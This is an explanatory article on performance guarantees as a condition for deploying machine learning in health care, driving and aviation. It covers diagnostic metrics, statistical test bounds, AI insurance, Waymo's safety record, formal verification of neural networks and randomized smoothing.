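# Performance guarantees as a condition for deploying machine learning in health care and other high-stakes settings

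## What is a performance guarantee for a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In health care, developers have built such systems to warn that a patient may have sepsis, read chest X-rays and predict who will catch an infection in hospital. Others steer cars or advise on parole. Because a wrong output can lead to someone's death or loss of liberty, many researchers, clinicians and regulators argue that nobody should rely on such a system until its performance in real use is known. A performance guarantee makes that demand precise by stating a bound on how the system will behave in a specified use, for instance that an alert will catch at least 85 of every 100 patients who have the condition.

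### From examples to decisions

To train a model, a developer gathers past cases whose outcome is already known. Each case pairs some features $x$ (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) with a label $y$ (the patient had sepsis, or did not). The developer also picks a loss function $L$, which puts a number on the gap between the model's prediction $h(x)$ and the truth. A computer then adjusts the model until the average loss over the $m$ training cases is as low as it can get:

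$$\text{average loss} = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that this formula captures little of what people mean by safety. It is an average, so a model can score well overall and do badly on an uncommon kind of patient. The loss is an abstract distance that doesn't account for death or disability unless the developer includes them. The theory behind the method also assumes that the training cases come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on later, which may be false.

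The developer then tests the model on cases kept out of training, but it is easy to separate the cases incorrectly. If a collection of chest X-rays holds several images of each patient, a developer who splits it by image instead of by patient will test the model partly on people whose images it trained on. *Do no harm*, a roadmap for machine learning in medicine (Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg, 2019), discusses this problem and also describes a case that a test score would not have exposed. Clinicians reviewed the drugs that one model associated with a high risk of *Clostridium difficile* infection and found oral vancomycin, which is a treatment for the infection. The model was apparently detecting, in part, that doctors had already begun treatment.

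Most clinical models output a score, often an estimated probability. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the score triggers an action, such as paging a doctor.

### The basic metrics

Once the threshold is in place, every patient falls into one of four groups. The system flags some people who have the condition (true positives, TP) and misses others (false negatives, FN). It flags some people who do not have it (false positives, FP) and clears the rest (true negatives, TN). Four ratios follow:

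- Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags.
- Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of people without it whom the system clears.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value (NPV), TN / (TN + FN), is the share of cleared people who do not.

A teaching sheet from the University of Florida (2026) adds the flag rate, the share of all cases that the system flags, which roughly reflects the workload for ward staff. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the system is right given the patient's true condition, which staff don't yet know when an alert arrives. A nurse who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

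Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a 2019 article in BMC Medicine, reports one model's results at several thresholds in a group where 41% of people had the condition. At a predicted risk threshold of 10%, sensitivity was 97% and specificity 70%. At a threshold of 41%, they were 83% and 88%. At 0.1%, sensitivity was 100% but specificity was zero because the model flagged practically everyone, so sensitivity alone tells readers very little about a model's performance.

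Developers often report the area under the curve, a single number that summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds. Wiens and colleagues warn that it may be irrelevant to much of clinical practice, since it includes thresholds that produce more false alarms than any hospital would tolerate. They prefer positive predictive value and sensitivity at a threshold that a hospital might use.

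If staff read the score as a probability, its calibration matters too. A model has good probability calibration when its predicted risks match the observed rates, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. A model can tell sick and healthy patients apart and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it could rank every patient correctly but put everyone's risk at half its true value. OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, notes that calibration can change over time, between places and between clinical settings.

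### One model in two hospitals

Suppose a vendor sells the same alert, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to two hospitals. The condition is present in 20% of monitored patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. The calculation for every 1,000 patients is as follows.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Flagged among them | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
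| Flagged among them | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 15.5% |
| NPV | 720 / 740 = 97.3% | 882 / 884 = 99.8% |

In general, with prevalence $p$ (the share of patients who have the condition),

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

When the condition is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. About two in three alerts are correct at A, but fewer than one in six are correct at B. The same software meets a vendor's guarantee of 90% sensitivity in both places, but at B it fails to meet a guarantee that most alerts will be correct.

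A test's positive predictive value (PPV) can be much lower in one population than in another. *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation* discusses an imaging study of 31 patients whom doctors already suspected of having a cerebral aneurysm or a bleed. Of these, 23 (74%) had an aneurysm, and the PPV was 91%. In a lower-risk screening population, prevalence would be around 2%, according to the article. At that prevalence, the study's sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 75% would give a PPV of about 7%. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and both tend to change with the mix of patients.

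### The parts of a guarantee

So a percentage alone guarantees nothing. A fictional guarantee for hospital A might run:

> From January to June, the alert will flag at least 85% of adults on the medical wards who develop sepsis. We state this with 95% confidence, provided that laboratory equipment and admission criteria stay as they were during testing. If an audit finds that the rate has fallen below 85%, we will switch the alert off.

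The guarantee bounds sensitivity, which leaves the number of false alarms open. It also specifies a population and a period. In medicine, it needs to specify the whole context of use, which includes the equipment, staff, workflow and decision at a given place as well as the patients. The bound is 85%. The confidence level describes the method used to calculate the bound. If an analyst repeated the whole test many times, with fresh patients each time, the method would give a true bound in at least 95% of the repetitions. How high a bound the hospital can state at that confidence depends on how many cases it tested. The proviso about equipment and admissions is an assumption, and if it fails, the hospital no longer has grounds for the 85%. The last part covers what happens if the guarantee is breached.

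In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for patients. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that the system agrees with human clinicians 99.2% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that this number came from 500 urgent-care cases that the company itself had reviewed. In terms of the list above, the quantity is agreement with physicians' treatment plans, not whether those plans were right. The population is urgent-care patients, while the pilot covers renewals of 190 common medications, so the figure is a test result from a related task. As reported, it has no confidence level, and there is no consequence if renewals fall short of it.

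### Four kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four things, which differ in what they rest on.

A mathematical proof establishes a property of the model as a mathematical function. An engineer might prove that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a given scan can alter the model's classification of it. The proof covers every such change, including untested ones, and needs no confidence level. It does not show that the classification was medically correct.

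A statistical bound comes from counting errors on real cases and calculating how much worse the true error rate could plausibly be. Its great advantage over a proof is that it concerns patients, but it covers only patients who resemble those in the count. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the next outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where the probabilities themselves are unknown or only partly known. A statistical bound accounts for chance in the sample but assumes that the sample represents future patients.

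An institution that gives a procedural assurance commits to testing a system before use, monitoring it during use, and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. The procedure often includes abstention, in which the system declines to answer and passes the case to a human. The Utah pilot relies mostly on procedural assurances. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and after that, Fortune reported, the company samples 10% at random. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes three phases, regular reports and a power to require changes. About three months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. The office had received no report of a serious safety incident and thought it was too early for firm conclusions. These steps can limit how long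 a fault goes unnoticed, but none of them bounds an error rate. How well they limit that time depends on details such as the sampling rate. Under a 10% sample, ten faulty renewals would all escape review about one time in three ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

The last kind of guarantee is a contract in which a vendor promises a level of performance and owes money if the system falls short. An insurer usually backs the promise.

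### What warranties and insurance cover

A slide deck from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes two products. In one, the maker of an AI system gives its customers a performance guarantee and insures itself against having to pay out. In the other, a company that uses AI insures its own losses from underperformance. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a version that the insurer Mosaic launched with Munich Re in 2026, with limits of up to €15 million. It pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the vendor and customer agreed on beforehand, such as detecting 95% of manufacturing defects or 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, the underwriters want historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

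How much a guarantee covers depends heavily on the assumptions in its terms. One80's *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a warranty from Armilla, a company that assesses AI models and insures their performance. The limit was $1 million per contract and $3 million per model. A customer had to notify the vendor first, allow time for a repair, and then supply the data needed to reproduce the failure. The warranty excluded use with data that were incomplete or misleading relative to the data Armilla had evaluated, use outside the intended purpose, and changes by the vendor that altered the model's performance. It also excluded failures arising from force majeure, which included fire, disease and war. A hospital with unusual patients, or one in the middle of an epidemic, might have found it hard to claim. Other contracts are broader. Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes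 cover for a loan-decision model that includes drift in the data and shifts in borrowers' behaviour.

Most of this market covers financial loss. Munich Re calls its product suited to "high frequency, low severity events", close to the opposite of a missed sepsis case, and its published client examples are mainly in lending, fraud and cybersecurity. Some insurance does cover physical harm. HSB, an insurer in the Munich Re group, sells small businesses an AI liability policy that can cover bodily injury, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its system. It is unsettled whether a company in Doctronic's position carries the responsibility that a prescribing doctor would. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello says the courts "have not worked that out, mostly because they have not been asked ...".

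Insurers' capacity to cover losses is another limit. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, considers narrow predictive models relatively insurable, but warns that a malfunction in a generative system used for diagnosis or treatment planning could cause more harm than traditional insurance can cover. Meanwhile, ordinary policies increasingly exclude generative AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 US states by the middle of the year.

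Even generous insurance would pay only after the harm, and money does not undo a death. Insurance may also lead companies to neglect the safety of their systems, a moral hazard that the Geneva Association lists among the obstacles to insuring AI. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* comes close to presenting this hazard as a benefit when it asks why anyone should perform long proof-of-concept trials "when the outcome is insured". That is a fair question for a fraud filter, since the loss and the remedy are both money, but in a hospital the trial is how staff would find out if the alerts were wrong.

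Insurance can also encourage prevention. An insurer that demands audits, certification and a record of past performance gives the vendor a reason to produce evidence of the other three kinds, and the prevention comes from that evidence. *AI Insurance* (Stern, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2022) argues that well-designed products would reduce uncertainty about liability for manufacturers and clinicians and so speed the adoption of beneficial tools.

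### The proposal

The proposal examined here is that no machine-learning system should be used where its errors can kill or seriously harm people until a performance guarantee exists for that use. The proposal does not specify whether the guarantee must be a proof, a statistical bound, a procedure or some combination, or how strict the bound must be, but a promise of compensation would not be enough. In 2019, Wiens and colleagues listed "how much accuracy is sufficient for deployment?" among the field's unanswered questions. Statistics alone cannot answer that question, because the public accepts more harm in some settings than in others. As Varshney and Alemzadeh observe, it tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

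## How much can be guaranteed by testing alone?

The fictional guarantee for hospital A was that, with 95% confidence, the alert would catch at least 85% of sepsis cases. Whether the hospital could honestly sign it depends on how many septic patients it had tested the alert on and how many of them the alert had missed. The same short calculation applies to cars and aircraft. It assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet later, and that the outcomes of different cases are independent of one another. The first assumption often fails in hospitals, since patients and equipment differ from place to place. For now, this section assumes that both hold, because even then testing alone can guarantee surprisingly little.

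### Fifty-nine sick patients

Let $p$ be the share of sick patients that the alert misses in the long run. The chance that it catches one sick patient is $1-p$, and the chance that it catches $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose it does catch all $n$. A low miss rate would explain that, but so would a higher one plus some luck. The usual convention is to rule out any miss rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

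$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An alert that missed none of 100 sick patients may still have a true miss rate of about 3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

By the same equation, a hospital that wants to show with 95% confidence that the alert misses fewer than 5% of sick patients needs to test it on 59 sick patients with no misses, since $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95 = 58.4$.

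| Miss rate to rule out | Sick patients needed, with no misses | Patients to monitor at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 950 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

The expense comes from the last column, the number of patients to monitor. Sensitivity can be measured only on patients who have the condition, so where 2% have it, a hospital has to monitor about 2,950 patients to find 59 who do. Staff also have to determine whether each patient has the condition, including those the alert didn't flag, or missed cases won't be counted.

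Real alerts do miss people. If the test allows up to $k$ misses, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

To show with 95% confidence that an alert misses no more than 5% of sick patients, a hospital must test it on 59 sick patients if it misses none, 93 if it misses one and 124 if it misses two. The hospital has to choose the number of tolerated misses beforehand. If it plans for 59 patients but extends the test to 93 after one miss and to 124 after a second, an alert that misses exactly 5% of sick patients would pass about 9% of the time, nearly double the 5% risk the test is meant to allow.

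Good systems also often fail small tests. An alert with a true miss rate of 2%, well below the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 59 patients. If the test uses 124 patients and allows two misses, the chance of passing rises to about 55%.

A bound for all patients may not hold for a particular group. If four of the 59 were pregnant, the test rules out only miss rates above 53% for pregnant patients. Each subgroup needs 59 sick patients of its own. If a group makes up a tenth of patients and has the same prevalence, the hospital would need to monitor about 29,500 people to find that many. If the hospital wants ten such bounds to all hold at once with 95% confidence, it needs around 104 sick patients in each group.

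The same limit applies to the Utah prescription pilot. If doctors found no fault in the 250 renewals they check for a category of medication, the true fault rate could still be 1.2%, or 120 faulty renewals in every 10,000. That rate may be tolerable if a typical fault is a wrong pack size, but it is not if the fault kills the patient.

### Failures too rare to count

Designers of life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, have historically aimed for a probability of failure between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ over a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long it would take to establish such a probability by running the system and waiting for failures.

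A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight has an average time to failure of about $10 / 10^{-9} = 10^{10}$ hours. The first failure should come after about 1.1 million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies around the clock. Butler and Finelli note that even this is too short, because a test that stops at a single failure is very likely to pass a bad system or reject a good one. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound at this failure rate would take $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours without any failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

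Engineers had hoped to get around this in several ways. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure rate per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

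Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but showing how much rarer requires evidence that the failures are independent. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. The same problem can arise in medicine, where a second model or a tired radiologist may overlook the same faint tumour as the first model.

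The one exception in their analysis is a system that receives few inputs in use and that testers can run far faster than real time. Such a system could in theory reach these levels. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Many diagnostic models fit this description because a computer can process stored scans very quickly. But a hospital lacks enough patients for such a test, since a million scans are useful only if they come from about a million different people and somebody has established the right diagnosis for each.

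Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, published a parallel analysis in 1993, using Bayesian statistics. In the Bayesian approach, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose an assessor with no initial preference among failure rates watches a system run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing works out as

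$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor can give only even odds of another 1,000. To put the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight at $10^{-9}$, the assessor must have observed $10^{10}$ failure-free hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure. This agreement shows that the obstacle is not specific to one school of statistics. Anyone who wants to make a much stronger claim after a short test needs strong grounds for confidence from outside the test.

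### 275 million miles

Driving is less demanding than flying, since human drivers set a lower standard. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than people do. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. With miles in place of patients, the zero-failure formula gives

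$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275{,}000{,}000$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, and it would have to do so without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

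All this shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Measuring safety takes longer for safer cars. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

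Lesser harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so bounding a fleet's injury rate at the human rate takes about 3.9 million miles without an injury. A real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without one, but useful comparisons with human drivers are still possible early on. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers after only 7.1 million miles.

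Fewer injuries should mean fewer deaths if the same mistakes cause both minor and fatal crashes and the difference is mainly speed and luck. That seems a reasonable guess for most driving. It fails for faults that rarely show up but usually kill when they do, which are the faults safety engineers worry about most. A dosing system could have such a fault despite an excellent record on small errors.

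### Starting with some confidence

The other reply is that engineers already have some evidence about a car's safety before it goes on the road, because they have run simulations and checked the parts they can check. Strigini returned to the problem with Zhao, Salako and other colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which reworks the RAND calculation to take such evidence into account.

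An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to supply a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so they tend to pick a convenient curve. When the road test produces few failures or none, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less detail. The assessor states an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, such as a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and a probability $\theta$ that the car already meets it. The method then gives the least favourable result from all the sets of beliefs consistent with those statements.

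For a car with no failures in $n$ miles, it is fairly easy to see what the least favourable beliefs are. They put all of $\theta$ on a car that only just meets the goal, and all the rest on a car that is only just worse than the acceptable limit $p$, since this is the bad car that a road test would find hardest to expose. Bayes' rule then gives a minimum for the probability that the car is within the limit:

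$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here $p$ is the human death rate, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, practically the same as the RAND figure, and one who starts at 10% needs about 476 million.

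So prior evidence can reduce the required driving by three-quarters, or increase it. The 90% starting figure needs strong justification, because an assessor who began at 95% would need no road test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how similar systems, checked in similar ways, performed over long use. They place particular weight on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means even when they cannot verify the machine learning. A hospital equivalent might be a fixed maximum dose that no model can override. It is hard to see what would justify a high $\theta$ for a diagnostic model with no such safeguard and few predecessors with long records.

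Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay out of reach. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, report that even cautious use of the method can go wrong if the records are poor. They study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned manoeuvre. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, an assessor who is trying to be careful can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Many hospital logs of "alert errors" would have the same defect.

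### What Waymo's miles have shown

According to Waymo's safety page, its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, close to the RAND distance. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
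| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious crashes where they would have had 58. Chance cannot explain differences that large. If the human rates are correct, the 95% confidence intervals for the reduction are roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious crashes.

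Chance can explain some of the results for single cities. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

The bigger question is whether the human crash rates are the right ones. Waymo builds them from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments. Each choice is defensible, but together they change the results a lot.

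*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They did not adjust for where in each city the cars drove or for crashes that human drivers did not report. For human drivers in San Francisco, they calculated a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark.

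The study found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For non-fatal injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. This ratio is very close to Waymo's own estimate, which came from a quite different method, and that agreement is probably the best reason to believe the result. The results for individual cities and crash types are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but it came from three crashes and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69.

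Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in about 127 million miles, neither directly the company's responsibility. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, correctly pointed out to Zipper that this is a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles. But two crashes support almost no conclusion in either direction, since the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about a seventh of the average to four and a half times it. The RAND threshold of 275 million miles assumed no deaths, and with two it rises to 578 million. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles.

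Critics have other complaints. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that most of the driving had been on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark addresses part of this, but a good record on city streets still puts no bound on the risk of freeway driving. Koopman noted that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so fewer people are at risk. This must make the injury figures look somewhat better, but airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they inflated fell by the same 82%. Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that outsiders know too little about how often remote staff help the cars. If they help often, the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together, and it would not apply to a service with fewer staff.

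The data also have gaps. Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if the report does not arrive in time. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because its competitors did not publish comparable mileage, and nobody can calculate a bound from crash reports without mileage.

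Waymo gathered all this evidence by carrying the public, so the evidence could not have been a condition for starting. The company bases its decision to release a version on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and uses the crash data to check that judgement afterwards. The data also combine many versions of the software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the new version might behave quite differently. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in mid-2026, it would need well over a year without a death to reach 275 million miles again after each reset. Salako and Muhammad cite work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence over from the old version to the new one, but the assessor first needs reason to believe that the update was an improvement.

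## Can good behaviour be proved mathematically instead of measured?

Testing covers only the cases that somebody tried, while a proof could cover every case. A trained neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so in principle people can prove things about it, as with any other formula. Computer scientists call this formal verification. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. It may find one (a counterexample), prove that none exists, or run out of time.

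### How a verifier works

Each node in a network computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer. In many networks, the node then applies a function called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A toy network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1. It has two nodes, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, and its output is $a + b$. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, a verifier might first try the quick method of tracking each node's range. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so this method only shows that the output is at most 2. The bound is loose because $a$ and $b$ can never both be large. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, $b$ is zero and the output is at most 1. If $x < 0$, $a$ is zero and the output is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the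 property is proved.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers are practical only when they can rule out nearly all of these cases without checking them individually.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

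Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could still miss a fault lying between the simulated points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier to look for such faults. Previous dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Some of their results were:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all, in about 8 hours |
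| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved in about 5 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

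The last counterexample was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the row above arose because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

Even the successful proofs cover only the advice. To prove that two aircraft will stay apart, engineers would also need to model how both move after the advice arrives, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Their program also used rounded arithmetic. They checked the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not make the results fully sound.

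### What the tools can do now

Researchers hold a yearly competition for verification tools. By 2025, the organisers allowed tools about two minutes for each ACAS Xu question, some of which had originally taken days. The 2025 winner settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 ranked tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

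The largest of these networks has 138 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training), but its size overstates what the tools can do. The competition included only 18 questions about it, some of which let just one pixel vary. Transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, are much harder to verify. The two image transformers in the competition's dedicated test have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, whereas modern chatbots have billions of parameters. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each image, the tools must determine whether the answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range.

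Verifiers can have bugs. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although most of these errors came from one tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. That seems increasingly sensible now that verifiers are so easy to write. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the 2026 runner-up over two months.

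Researchers can avoid the rounding problem by verifying the code that actually runs instead of an idealised network, but this is far harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for current software verifiers at networks of roughly 64 to 512 neurons.

### Certifying a radius with noise

Randomized smoothing gets around the size limit by treating the network as a sealed box. Its user takes an image, makes many copies with random noise added, runs the classifier on each and adopts the most common answer. A small change to the image makes little difference to the noisy copies, so the majority answer is hard to shift. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how hard:

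$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, and no change to the image smaller than $R$ can alter the majority answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, with black as 0 and white as 1. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier gives its most common answer on at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies and each other answer on at most a share $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.933) = 1.5$.

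Suppose a classifier chooses between "tumour" and "no tumour", $\sigma$ is 0.5, and all 100 noisy copies of a scan come back as "no tumour". Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, but the formula for a clean run of test patients works for noisy copies too. With 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/100} = 0.933$, so $p_B$ is at most 0.067. The radius is then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.75$$

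The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these results. If someone changes the image by a distance $d$, that classifier still returns "no tumour" for a share $\Phi(1.5 - d/\sigma)$ of noisy copies, where $\Phi$ converts positions on the bell curve back into probabilities. When $d$ reaches 0.75, this share falls to one half and "no tumour" loses its majority.

A radius of 0.75 allows a change of 191 grey levels out of 255 in a single pixel, or 6 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. If the change is spread evenly over a scan of 512 by 512 pixels, the limit is less than half a grey level per pixel. So the certificate covers subtle tampering with a few pixels, but not a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter.

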